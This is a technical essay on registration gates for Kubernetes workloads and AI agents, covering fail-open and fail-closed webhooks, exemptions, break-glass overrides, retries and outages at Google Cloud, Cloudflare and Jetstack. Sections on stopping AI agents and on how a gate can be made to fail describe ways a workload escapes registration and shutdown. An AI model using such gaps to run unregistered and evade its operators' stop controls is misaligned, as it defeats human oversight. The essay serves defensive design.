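# Fail-open defaults, exemptions and emergency overrides in gates on running workloads

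## What an execution gate does, and how a workload can run without passing it

An execution gate is a check that a workload must pass before it may start. The workload can be a container (a program packaged with the files it needs), a scheduled job or an AI agent. The condition can be anything a machine can look up, such as a valid signature on the software or an entry in a registry. A registry here is a record of running workloads that lists an owner for each and a way to stop it. An organisation that requires registration wants to be able to find and shut down anything that runs.

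Some workloads still start unregistered, meaning they run without an entry in the registry. This can happen when the gate fails and the platform lets launches through, when a standing exemption covers the workload, or when somebody uses an emergency override. Platform teams build these exceptions on purpose, because a gate without any can stop a system from repairing itself. Anyone who sets up or judges these exceptions first needs to know where the gate sits and when it acts.

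### Why registration comes before running

A stop order works from a list. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a shutdown procedure for AI agents under test. The test environment keeps a record of the work each agent starts or hands on to others, including scheduled tasks and the permissions behind them. When the time comes to stop, a controller uses those records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable the schedules and revoke access. Stopping the agent alone would not do, since a program that the agent launched can keep running without it. A task missing from the records is one that the controller will not cancel by name. (The article is a design argument and reports no trial of the procedure.)

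Operators also have blunter ways to stop a workload. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, identifies at least six places to halt one: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware underneath and the power supply. None of them gives a perfect stop. A halted model produces nothing more, but other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued. Wider halts also disrupt more unrelated activity. Lu likewise notes that where records are incomplete, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks because nobody can single out the affected ones. So when a workload is missing from an organisation's registry, either it survives a targeted stop or the operators widen the stop until it takes down things they wanted to keep.

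An incident is a bad time to face that choice for the first time. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells teams to work out beforehand what they could isolate without breaking production, and to list the roles, keys and service accounts an AI system uses.

The registry has to come first because an organisation that lets everything start and then scans for workloads without an entry will miss any job that starts and ends between two scans. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with a detector that scans a workstation at intervals for unapproved AI agents. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three and missed agents that were active too briefly. The test bench was small and synthetic and ran on a single machine, so the one-in-three figure is weak evidence about detection on a cluster, where a central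 server already holds a list of the jobs it has accepted. However, periodic scans of a cluster would still miss short-lived jobs.

Late registration also leaves a permanent gap in the record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal register for AI agents, modelled on those for companies, vehicles and ships, which must register before they trade, drive or sail. An agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. The analogy does not show that registration works well in practice, but the same gap arises on a software platform. Reconciliation, which compares what is running with what is registered and then registers or stops anything unregistered, can add the missing entry but cannot supply an approval that nobody gave.

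### One launch request, step by step

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, illustrates where such a gate can go. Clients send their requests to a component called the API server. The unit they ask for is usually a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. Suppose a program that launches agent jobs asks for one new pod. According to the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, the request passes through these stages.

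1. Authentication. The API server works out who is asking, typically from the request's headers or a client certificate. It tries its authentication modules in turn until one succeeds. If none does, it returns error 401 and the request ends.
2. Authorisation. The API server checks whether this user may perform this action on this object. Approval by any one module is enough. If all of them deny the request, the client gets error 403.
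3. Mutating webhooks. Here admission begins. An admission webhook is an outside service that the API server asks before it stores a new or changed object. The mutating ones run first, one after another, and may alter the pod, for example by adding a helper container or filling in a default. The API server may call some of them a second time if a later one has changed the object again.
4. Validating webhooks. Once the changes are complete, the API server calls these in parallel. They cannot alter the pod. Each returns a response that allows or forbids it, and a single refusal ends the request.
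5. Storage. The API server writes the pod to the cluster's object store. Only after that do other components choose a machine for it and start its containers.

A registration check belongs in the fourth stage. The second stage is too early because authorisation is based on the user, the action and the object concerned, whereas admission also has access to the pod's contents, where the launcher can put a registry identifier for the gate to look up. The third stage is also too early because another mutating webhook could change the identifier after the check. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore recommends a validating webhook for any policy that depends on the object's final state. A single refusal during admission is also enough to reject the request, so no other component can override a failed registration check, whereas in the first two stages a single approval is enough to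 pass.

Either the launcher or the webhook can write the registry entry. The launcher can register the job first, so that the webhook only looks it up, or the webhook can write the entry while admitting the pod. The second design saves the launcher a step, but approval by one webhook does not guarantee that the pod will ever exist: another webhook may refuse it, the write to storage may hit a conflict, or the server may lose power. The registry then lists a workload that never ran. For this reason, Kubernetes requires any webhook that changes outside records to have a reconciliation mechanism. Registering first can also leave an entry without a workload, but the resulting wasted stop command is a less serious error than failing to send one to a workload that has no entry.

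The API server calls a webhook only for requests that match the webhook's rules. Before trusting a gate, a reviewer should check whether those rules cover pods themselves or only the higher-level objects that usually create pods. The reviewer should also check whether the rules still match when a client submits the same kind of object through another version of the API. The default setting, Equivalent, matches these requests, but the alternative, Exact, does not. Static pods need a separate check because software on the individual machine manages them. The API server holds only a tracking copy of each static pod, and changes to the copy do not affect the pod. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* suggests confining static pods to specific namespaces, which are named partitions of the cluster.

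### The gate acts once

Admission checks run when a client creates, changes, deletes or connects to an object. They do not repeat while a pod runs. For example, according to Kubernetes, the API server's built-in admission controller DenyServiceExternalIPs rejects every new use of a network setting that can let somebody intercept traffic, but leaves existing uses in place.

A registration gate behaves the same way. When a team switches it on, everything already running continues, registered or not. If the gate lapses for one minute, the workloads that started during that minute are still running after it recovers. The lifetime of a workload therefore matters as much as the length of the lapse, because an agent job might finish in ten minutes while a service might run for months. The gate also does nothing if somebody deletes a workload's registry entry an hour after launch.

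### Fail open, fail closed, exemption, break-glass

If a gate returns no decision, for example because it has crashed or takes too long, a system that fails open allows the request and one that fails closed refuses it. When the gate is working and rejects a request, both systems block the launch.

Version 3.17 of Gatekeeper, a widely used policy webhook for Kubernetes, fails open by default. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, it allows requests when the webhook is down or unreachable, so its rules aren't enforced during that time, and a separate audit is supposed to flag anything admitted in violation of them. Kubernetes itself has the opposite default for webhooks in general. Unless someone has changed the failurePolicy setting, the API server rejects a request if the call to the webhook fails. An outage then also blocks workloads that have a valid registry entry.

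An exemption is a standing rule that the gate does not apply to certain workloads. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a webhook that signals to AI agents that they should keep out of a cluster, or denies their requests. The webhook excludes the system namespaces and exempts the system's identities and its own. It also has a short timeout and fails open. These choices are all meant to keep a faulty webhook from blocking the cluster it runs in. One gate can therefore have both an exemption, which always lets some workloads through unchecked, and a fail-open default, which lets the rest through unchecked only when the gate fails.

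Break-glass is an emergency override that lets a person start a workload the gate would refuse, and records its use. Kubernetes has a built-in controller that queries an outside service to check whether a pod may use a given software image, and users can attach notes to the pod for that service to read. The Kubernetes documentation gives as examples a request to "break glass" and the number of the ticket that documents the request. Kubernetes does not validate these notes, and anyone who may create the pod can write one, so the override is only as strict as the outside service's check of the ticket.

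Break-glass differs from the other routes in the record it leaves. When a launch gets through because the gate did not respond, or because an exemption meant that the API server never called it, the gate's own log may contain nothing. The API server's standard count of webhook rejections leaves out launches that a fail-open gate let pass, so an operator has to count those separately. The standard count does include outages under a fail-closed gate, because those end in rejections.

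### Two principles from 1975

People in computer security argued about these choices long before clusters existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which are directly relevant to execution gates.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder extend it past normal operation to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. These phases are difficult for a launch gate, since a cluster recovering from an outage has to start many things at once and the gate may be one of them. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of saving the result of a check to gain speed, and require saved results to be updated whenever someone's authority changes. An admission gate does poorly by this standard because, at best, it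 checks every pod at creation and doesn't check it again while it runs.

The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that‌ identifies what to exclude tends to fail by allowing access, which can go unnoticed in normal use. They had design and implementation errors in mind, but extending the argument to outages seems sound. When a fail-closed gate goes down, every team whose jobs don't start will notice, but a fail-open gate could be down all day before anyone looked.

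The case for refusing is not conclusive, because Saltzer and Schroeder also count denial of use among the three kinds of security violation. An intruder who can disable a fail-closed gate can stop every launch behind it. They also present their principles as warnings, so a design that departs from one needs careful review to make sure that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. The door is shut by default and nobody can enter through it from outside, but it has a built-in exception that lets people inside leave in an emergency.

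Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the idea behind Gatekeeper's audit, which they call compromise recording. A reliable record that a breach has happened might replace a mechanism that prevents it. They thought this was of limited use in computers, because it is hard to guarantee discovery once somebody has broken the security. Their doubt applies fully when a person or an agent wants to keep a workload off the list. It applies less to ordinary outages, because an unregistered job that nobody meant to hide is easier to find than an intruder who covers his tracks.

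### A platform to reckon with

How much this matters depends on volume. Suppose a platform starts 20,000 agent jobs a day, and 99.9% of the time its registration gate answers yes or no before the API server stops waiting. The number of unregistered jobs the platform ends up with still depends first on what the API server does with a launch when no answer comes.

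## Deciding what happens when the gate does not answer

In Kubernetes, each webhook has a failurePolicy setting that controls what happens when the webhook does not answer. It can be set to Fail, which makes the gate fail closed, or Ignore, which makes it fail open. On the example platform, the API server will use this setting for about 20 of the 20,000 launches a day.

### What counts as no answer

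According to Kubernetes, the failure policy covers timeouts and "unrecognized errors". The API server waits 10 seconds by default, and an administrator can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. Errors include a crashed or unreachable webhook, but some are less obvious. After an upgrade, the API server and the webhook may no longer share a version of their message format. Every call then fails, so under Ignore the gate is off for the whole cluster even though nothing has crashed. Errors can also occur in match conditions, the short expressions that determine whether the API server calls the webhook. If the API server cannot evaluate one of them and none of the others is false, it skips the call and applies the failure policy.

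The failure policy has no effect on failures in the services a webhook depends on. A registration webhook usually has to query a registry that runs elsewhere. If the registry is down, the webhook is still running and must still respond. If its code catches the error and returns "allowed", the API server treats the response as an ordinary approval and the launch goes through, even with failurePolicy set to Fail.

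Time limits can also nest in this way. SUSE gives a default limit of two seconds for evaluating a policy in Kubewarden, a policy engine for Kubernetes, while the API server's default is ten seconds. When the two seconds run out, the API server is still waiting, so the outcome depends on what the webhook returns. A reviewer should therefore test separately with the webhook stopped and with the webhook running but the registry unreachable.

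The timeout also affects how often the gate fails. Kubernetes recommends short timeouts because every call delays the launch, and Gatekeeper's example configuration uses three seconds. But a gate that answers 99.9% of requests within ten seconds may answer fewer within three. Under Ignore, shortening the timeout to speed up launches also lets more of them through unchecked.

### Defaults differ between tools

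Many clusters get their webhooks from tools whose own configuration may override Kubernetes' default of Fail. Like Gatekeeper, version 2.14 of KEDA, a tool that scales workloads in response to events, sets Ignore. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* tells administrators to set Fail themselves if they want validation to happen every time. Kyverno, a policy engine like Gatekeeper, keeps the stricter Fail as its default, with a ten-second timeout, according to its *Policy Settings* for version 1.6 from 2022.

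These defaults apply to particular versions, and KEDA's page is marked as not the latest. The only reliable way to know a cluster's setting is to read the value in the running cluster. One configuration can contain several webhooks, each with its own policy, so finding "Fail" once doesn't show that they all use it. In an example from Kubernetes' documentation, a single outside service handles two webhooks, one set to Ignore and the other to Fail.

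Ignore is a reasonable default for a webhook that catches configuration mistakes, where a missed check means somebody has to fix an object later. It is harder to defend for a check meant to ensure that operators can find everything that runs. An organisation that writes its registration rule in Gatekeeper gets Ignore unless somebody changes the setting.

### Mutating webhooks can fail open if something checks afterwards

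Kubernetes recommends Ignore for mutating webhooks, combined with a validating check on the object's final state. Suppose a mutating webhook adds a registry identifier to any pod whose launcher left it out. If it goes down under Ignore, pods that already have an identifier start normally, while pods without one reach the validating gate, which rejects them. Under Fail, the API server would reject both.

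This arrangement works only if the validating gate is running and set to Fail. Kubernetes also advises teams to consolidate small webhooks into one server, which simplifies operation but means that one crash can disable both the mutating webhook and the validating gate. If both are set to Ignore, a pod with no identifier then starts unchecked. If the validating gate is set to Fail, the same crash blocks every launch, even if the mutating webhook is set to Ignore.

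Kubernetes suggests starting a new mutating webhook in a test namespace with its failure policy set to Ignore, so that a configuration mistake does not disrupt anything important. The same caution makes sense for a registration gate, but somebody then has to change the setting to Fail. If everyone forgets, the gate will keep failing open, just as if the team had chosen that. The team should set the date of the change when it installs the gate.

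### The same twenty jobs a day

Suppose the gate has a 0.1% chance of failing on each launch, regardless of the job or who starts it. Failing open then admits 20 unchecked jobs a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. If the failures all happen in one outage instead, it lasts about 43 minutes, which is 0.1% of the month. At a steady pace, the platform also starts 600 jobs in that time.

The number running at any moment depends on how long they last. On average it equals the daily inflow times the lifetime in days:

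| Lifetime of each job | Unchecked jobs running, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.14 |
| 6 hours | 5 |
| 1 day | 20 |
| 30 days | 600 |

A job leaves this count when it ends or when reconciliation finds it, so frequent reconciliation has the same effect as a shorter lifetime.

The jobs may be more bunched than an average suggests. Right after a single 43-minute outage, all 600 six-hour jobs are running at once, and about six hours later they have all finished. The monthly average is still 5 jobs running at a time, but an operator who has to issue a stop order that afternoon has 600 jobs to stop.

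An unchecked job may still be registered. If launchers register their jobs first and the gate only looks up the entry, most jobs that start during an outage are in the registry. If 2% of launches lack an entry, 20 unchecked jobs a day include 0.4 unregistered ones on average, or two every five days. If the gate writes the entry, all 20 are unregistered.

Failing closed refuses the same 20 launches a day. Let *c* be the harm from refusing one job, *h* the expected harm from one unregistered job, and *u* the share of unchecked launches that have no registry entry. The daily harm is about 20 × *c* if the gate fails closed and 20 × *u* × *h* if it fails open, so failing closed is better when *u* × *h* is larger than *c*. A more reliable gate makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which option is better, because the number of affected launches multiplies both totals equally.

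Suppose, using invented figures, that a refused job costs $2. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody urgently needs to stop a given job, and not finding it would cost an extra $50,000, so *h* is $5. If the gate writes the registry entries, failing open costs $100 a day and failing closed costs $40. If launchers register first and 2% of launches lack an entry, failing open costs only $2 a day. The cheaper option therefore depends on who writes the registry entry, which the team may have decided long before anyone looked at failurePolicy.

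Few organisations could estimate *h* to within a factor of ten, so the calculation is mostly useful when one side is far larger than the other. It also assumes that failures are random, which is often untrue.

### Retries wear down a gate that fails open

Software that fails to start a job usually tries again. Consider a job with no registry entry, which the gate correctly refuses, and a launcher that retries every 15 minutes. That makes 96 attempts a day. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of meeting a gate failure, the probability of getting through at least once in *n* attempts is

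1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the job has got in at least once reaches 50% after a little over a week and 63% after 1,000 attempts, which take about ten and a half days. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a scheduled task whose owner forgot to register it will keep retrying on its own. Ten such tasks make 960 attempts a day, of which about one succeeds on average.

Retries also make failing closed less disruptive. If the gate fails and the API server refuses a registered job, the launcher tries again 15 minutes later and almost certainly succeeds, so the job is only briefly delayed. If failures are independent, the probability of two refusals in a row is one in a million, or about one job every 50 days on this platform. So where launchers retry automatically, failing closed is less disruptive than the simple comparison suggests, and failing open is riskier.

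To avoid the problem, a launcher should retry when the gate does not answer, but stop and notify the owner when the gate rejects the request. Kubernetes already counts rejections by a webhook separately from rejections caused by an error in calling it, so an operator can look for webhooks that repeatedly reject requests and trace those requests to the jobs behind them.

Real failures are rarely independent, because components that look separate tend to fail from a shared cause. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure in October 2026 at a data centre in its London region. A cable fault cut one of the site's two power feeds while engineers had the other disconnected for repairs. The active controller or its standby should have started the generators, but both ran identical logic and read the same sensors. Those sensors sat on the live side of the open breaker, so both controllers detected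 a healthy supply and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours. A double failure would have been very unlikely if the controllers had failed independently, but one mistake disabled both.

The same incident shows why gate failures may coincide with a rush of launches. Workloads from the failed zone moved to neighbouring zones and used up the capacity there. Kubernetes similarly warns that an outage triggers many pod updates at once, and that the webhook server may time out under the load. In the worked example, the 43-minute outage let 600 jobs through at the ordinary pace. If the platform were restarting work at five times that pace, 3,000 would get through.

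Clustering the gate's failures does little to stop a launcher that keeps retrying. If all of a month's failures fall in one 43-minute outage, a launcher that tries every 15 minutes will make at least two attempts during it, and a fail-open gate will admit every blocked job. Under a fail-closed gate, a registered job on the same schedule waits at most 45 minutes.

### When somebody can cause the failure

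If someone who wants to run an unregistered workload can also make the gate fail, a reviewer can't judge the gate's protection from its average failure rate, because that person can cause a failure when they need one.

Web browsers had this problem with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificates were then typically valid for several years, but if a thief copied a site's private key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate could revoke it early. Browsers used to ask the authority whether a certificate was still valid and accept it if no answer came, a practice called soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, argued against soft-fail in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually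 block the revocation check too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it works 99% of the time but not when it is needed.

ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) goes through the possible attackers one at a time. Someone running a fake wireless access point can block the revocation check, and so can a state that controls the cables into a country. An attacker who hijacks a site's domain name may be unable to block the check, but can attach an older statement that the certificate is good, which remains valid for days after the revocation. The hijacker can also get new certificates, since certificate authorities verify ownership by looking at the site or sending email to it. The post calls the remaining cases in which soft-fail would help absurdly specific.

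The alternative is hard-fail, in which the browser rejects the certificate when no answer comes. Langley thought it unworkable because connections fail at random, and hotel networks often block the authority's servers until the guest has logged in through a page that itself needs a certificate. If every browser required an answer, anyone who disabled one authority's servers would also make many websites unreachable, so attackers would start to target those servers. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disputes that hard-fail is impractical, reporting that GRC had used it in Firefox without a single problem since the option first appeared. That is useful evidence about one organisation's ordinary browsing, but it does not address the risk of attacks on the servers, which would become attractive targets only once most browsers depended on them.

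Langley allowed one exception, for checking the signature on a program that arrived by email. Soft-fail is still valuable there because the sender may not control the recipient's network, and an attacker would have to intercept network traffic as well as send the email. The value of soft-fail depends on whether the ability to attack comes with the ability to block the check.

Whether a registration gate should fail open depends on whether the people and programs it checks can stop it from answering. An engineer who forgot to register a job has no influence over the webhook, and a fail-open gate will catch most such mistakes on the first try. But anyone who can change the webhook's configuration, stop its pods, alter the network between it and the API server, or overload the registry could make the gate fail and let an unregistered job through. Kubernetes advises restricting who may edit webhook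 configurations and who has access to the namespace in which the webhook server runs. A reviewer should also check whether the programs that launch jobs share capacity with the gate, because a burst of launches could then slow the gate past its timeout without any special permission. Workloads from people or programs that could disturb the gate should go through one that fails closed, although a saboteur could then block launches.

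Chrome replaced online revocation checks with a daily list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, which Google compiled and sent to browsers through Chrome's update mechanism. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to keep doing so from the moment of the revocation, whereas they would only have to block an online check during the attack itself. Online checks were also slow. In Langley's 2012 figures, the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was close to a second.

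The pushed list was incomplete, largely because a complete one would have been too big. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley estimated that the 4.2 million revocations he found in a casual search would take up 39 megabytes. Planning five years ahead meant allowing for about 35 million revocations, or 300 megabytes for every user, including those on phones. He thought certificates that expire after a few days were the more likely solution, since a stolen one would soon be useless even if nobody revoked it.

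A registration gate could borrow both ideas. It can hold a full copy of the registry and look up entries locally, so that a short registry outage does not stop it from answering. Size should not be an obstacle here, because 20,000 launches a day come to 600,000 entries a month, and only a few servers need the copy. Remembering recent answers would be a poor substitute, since the gate would have nothing stored about a job it had not seen before. (Langley made a similar objection to the claim that browsers could rely on cached revocation checks, most of which covered only a single certificate.)

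An outdated copy of the registry also fails differently from an outdated revocation list, which lets through certificates revoked since the last update. Because the registry lists what to accept, the gate refuses jobs registered since the last update. The delay is a nuisance, but it is safer than accepting a job that should be refused. The gate can still make that error if somebody has removed a job's entry since the last update.

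Permission to run could work like a short-lived certificate, expiring unless the workload's registry entry is still there. Someone who caused one gate failure would then gain a few hours of running time rather than months. Since the gate acts only once, another component would have to stop workloads whose permission had expired.

### What three large outages show about failing closed

The best case for failing open comes from companies whose own checks took their services down.

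On 12 June 2025, requests to Google Cloud began to fail around the world. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkout and payments were affected, reprints Google's incident report. Requests pass through Service Control, which helps check that they are authorised and within quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota check to it and rolled it out region by region. The rollout never ran the faulty part of the code because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June somebody made such a change and accidentally left fields blank, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing as it restarted.

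Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. In the larger regions, the restarting programs then overloaded their shared database because Google had not made them wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. The worst-hit region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6pm Pacific time, more than seven hours after the outage began. Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails.

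Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two such outages within three weeks. The outage on 18 November 2025 was caused by a system that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. According to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), a change to database permissions put duplicate rows into a file used for the scoring. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to customers' sites got error pages.

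Cloudflare's accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. According to the post-mortem, customer traffic began failing at 11:28 UTC and had mostly recovered by 14:30, about three hours later, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan from December, gives approximately two hours and ten minutes. It concludes that the software should have fallen back on validated default settings when it could not read the file, and that the network should have let traffic through when the scoring module failed.

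Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did let traffic through in November but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many genuine visitors, so failing open at one point caused the next to fail closed. A registration system that writes a placeholder identifier during an outage could cause similar trouble. A later check may treat the placeholder as invalid and stop the job, or accept it and let the job keep running where nobody can find it.

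The outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability when they switched off an internal testing tool that did not support the new protection. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare then promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". If its systems found a corrupt configuration file, they would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. For some services, customers would probably be able to choose between failing open and failing closed.

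Cloudflare eventually adopted a policy that distinguishes between more cases than that promise did. In May 2026 it reported that its systems now use the last known good configuration where they can, which it calls "failing stale". Where that is impossible, engineers have chosen case by case whether to fail open, depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and they chose to do so for the bot scores.

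These outages are convincing evidence that a minor check can take down a major service. They are weaker evidence about registration gates, because the consequences of a missed check are so different. A web request without a bot score is over in moments, while a job that starts unregistered may run for a month. Published accounts are also biased towards fail-closed checks, because millions of people notice when one breaks and the company writes a post-mortem. A check that fails open for three hours may leave nothing to write about. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice between open and closed as one of many trade-offs between security and reliability, which people make even when they are not explicitly aware of it. After an outage people are very aware of reliability, so they may give too little weight to security in the promises they make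 that week.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that during the November outage, several high-profile sites routed their traffic around Cloudflare to stay online, and so lost its filtering. Aaron Turner of IANS Research estimated that they were without it for about eight hours. He advised those organisations to look for intruders who got in during that time and stayed after the protection returned. One company he was working with had seen a huge increase in log volume and could not yet separate attacks from noise. The report names no confirmed break-in, so it is evidence only that the sites were exposed.

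Turner's eight hours are longer than any of Cloudflare's figures for the outage. People had switched the protection off by hand, so somebody had to switch it back on. An automatic fail-open setting has the advantage of ending when the gate recovers. If a gate fails closed too often, people may remove it by hand, and it might then stay off far longer than the fault would have lasted.

### Choosing by type of workload

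A single setting for the whole platform will be wrong for some of its workloads. Kubernetes sets failurePolicy per webhook, not per workload, so a platform that wants some workloads to fail open and others to fail closed needs two webhook entries, each selecting its own namespaces by label. The same server can handle both. A reviewer should check that the two entries together cover every namespace and that the teams launching jobs cannot change the labels.

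The table assumes that the gate looks up entries in the local copy of the registry described above, so the failure policy applies only when the gate itself does not answer. The table follows from the arithmetic and cases in this section, and no study has tested it.

| Workload | When the gate gives no answer | Main reason | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases of long-running services | Fail closed | An unregistered service can stay for months, while a release can usually wait an hour | Releases retry automatically after an outage |
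| Extra or replacement copies of customer-facing services | Fail open | A refusal can turn a gate outage into a service outage | The service is already registered, and reconciliation covers any new copies |
| Batch and scheduled jobs that can wait | Fail closed | Retries turn most refusals into short delays | Launchers stop retrying when the gate has answered no |
| Short jobs with a hard deadline that cannot start other work | Fail open | Few run at once, and a late job may be worthless | The platform enforces a maximum running time, and launchers register first |
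| AI agents that can start other workloads | Fail closed | One unregistered agent can leave further unregistered jobs behind | Whether the jobs they start pass through the same gate |
| Anything launched by people or programs able to disturb the gate | Fail closed | They can choose when the gate fails | Who can edit, overload or disconnect the gate |
| Components that the cluster or the gate needs in order to restart | Use a narrow exemption | Failing closed can block the repair | The list of components is complete and short |
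| Any workload while the gate is on trial | Fail open | Configuration mistakes are likely | A named person has a date for switching to Fail |

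## Keeping the gate available enough to fail closed

A team will keep a gate set to Fail only if the gate's outages are rare and short. Outages are harder to prevent and to shorten when the gate runs on the cluster it guards, as admission webhooks commonly do.

### How a gate can block its own repair

Gatekeeper's documentation describes an extreme case in which somebody deletes every node (machine) in the cluster, stopping all copies of the webhook. The webhook cannot restart until the cluster has a node, but under Gatekeeper's default rules, the API server cannot add a node until the webhook approves the request. An administrator has to break this deadlock by hand, normally by deleting the webhook's configuration.

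A registration gate that covers only pods would get stuck one step later. The new node could join, but the API server would reject the gate's replacement pods because no gate was running to approve them. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* (Noble, 2022), a talk by a platform engineer, describes a cluster where this happened. Two copies of Kyverno's webhook, set to Fail, ran on separate machines that happened to be in the same failure domain, a group of equipment that can fail together. When that domain failed, the cluster lost both copies. Kubernetes tried to create new ones, but the API server rejected them, along with every other request that needed the webhook's approval.

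Planned shutdowns can have the same effect. Noble describes a test cluster that removed all its worker machines outside working hours to save money and relied on a scheduled job to bring applications back in the morning. This worked for weeks, until a colleague installed an application with a webhook set to Fail. That evening the webhook's pods stopped along with everything else, and the next morning the cluster could not create the pod for the job that would have restored them.

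Some of these circular dependencies involve more components. The Kubernetes documentation warns about two webhooks that check each other's pods, and about a webhook that checks the networking or storage components it needs. A registration gate also depends on its registry. If the registry runs on the same cluster and its pods have to pass the gate, then after a full shutdown the gate can't approve those pods until the registry is already running. A reviewer should list everything the gate needs to make a decision and check that none of it needs the gate's approval to start.

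### Jetstack's outage

Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes how a webhook took down a cluster run by Jetstack, a company that builds Kubernetes platforms for customers. Many teams shared the cluster to test their applications. Jetstack had installed the webhook, based on the general policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), to enforce custom rules.

During a working day, engineers upgraded the cluster's control plane, the machines that run the API server. They had done the same upgrade on another cluster earlier that day and expected no downtime. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) replaced the control-plane machines one at a time. The first new machine came up and took over all the API traffic. As the second started, it had to update a small configuration object in the system namespace to pass its health check. That update needed an answer from the OPA webhook,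 which had stopped responding, so the update timed out. The machine crashed and restarted repeatedly, and the upgrade stalled.

The failure then spread to the teams' applications. Because the API server was available only some of the time, the worker machines could not report their health. If a machine reports nothing for about ten minutes, GKE treats it as broken and replaces it, so GKE began to destroy and recreate all of them in an endless loop, and every team lost service. The engineers worked out the cause with help from Google's support staff, then restored the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration while the API server was briefly working.

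The OPA rules applied to only two kinds of network object, but the API server was also sending the webhook requests for other kinds, including the configuration object that blocked the upgrade. Jetstack later limited the webhook to those two kinds and to the namespaces that development teams use. It also added a liveness probe, a regular check that restarts a program when it stops responding. Egan adds that an alert on API response times might have given an early warning, because requests may have slowed as soon as the webhook was installed.

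The account does not give the webhook's failure policy. A later training exercise, iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, gives it as Fail but begins with GKE's machine repairs removing the webhook's pods. In the original account, the repairs came late and were a consequence. The difference matters because a webhook that hangs can do damage under either policy. Under Ignore, the API server still waits for the timeout before it lets a request through, so a caller that stops waiting sooner still fails. Jetstack's two fixes would help in both cases.

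### Shorter timeouts and narrower scope

A short timeout limits how long a hanging webhook can delay requests, but it also lets more launches through unchecked under Ignore and refuses more under Fail. Even a limit of a few seconds can cause refusals, although Kubernetes webhooks are expected to answer in milliseconds. If one check in 500 takes longer than three seconds, a three-second limit under Fail refuses 40 of the example platform's 20,000 launches a day, twice as many as the 0.1% failure rate assumed so far. Before shortening the timeout, a team should measure the slowest answers at the busiest time of day.

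Narrowing the gate's scope does not weaken enforcement if it excludes only requests the gate has no rule for. A registration gate must check the creation of pods, but it can ignore network objects, new machines and most updates to existing pods. When a machine or a zone fails, Kubernetes marks the affected pods as not ready so that traffic goes elsewhere, and a webhook that checks those updates can delay the rerouting. Somebody could still change a pod's registry identifier after launch, so a separate rule should forbid such changes.

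iximiuz Labs recommends Ignore unless the team can prove that the webhook is more available than whatever it guards. Its reasoning is that a missed check during a rare outage is better than a freeze on every change to the cluster. That is a good argument against a fail-closed webhook with a broad scope, but a gate that covers only new pods doesn't freeze the cluster. The exercise also suggests a useful question to ask before installing any webhook: if it is down for ten minutes, what still works? With a narrow registration gate, running pods carry on, and a container that crashes can restart inside its existing pod. The platform cannot create new pods, which means about 139 delayed launches in ten minutes, plus the replacements for any pods lost with a failed machine. The replacements are the main reason to treat customer-facing services differently.

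Exempting every pod and object that the cluster needs to stay up is much harder. Gatekeeper's documentation calls the system namespace a good starting place, but notes that machines do not belong to any namespace and that other namespaces can be critical. Even a ConfigMap, an ordinary object for storing settings, can serve as the lock that control components use to elect a leader. Google Cloud warns that a badly configured third-party webhook could stop GKE from managing its own system namespace.

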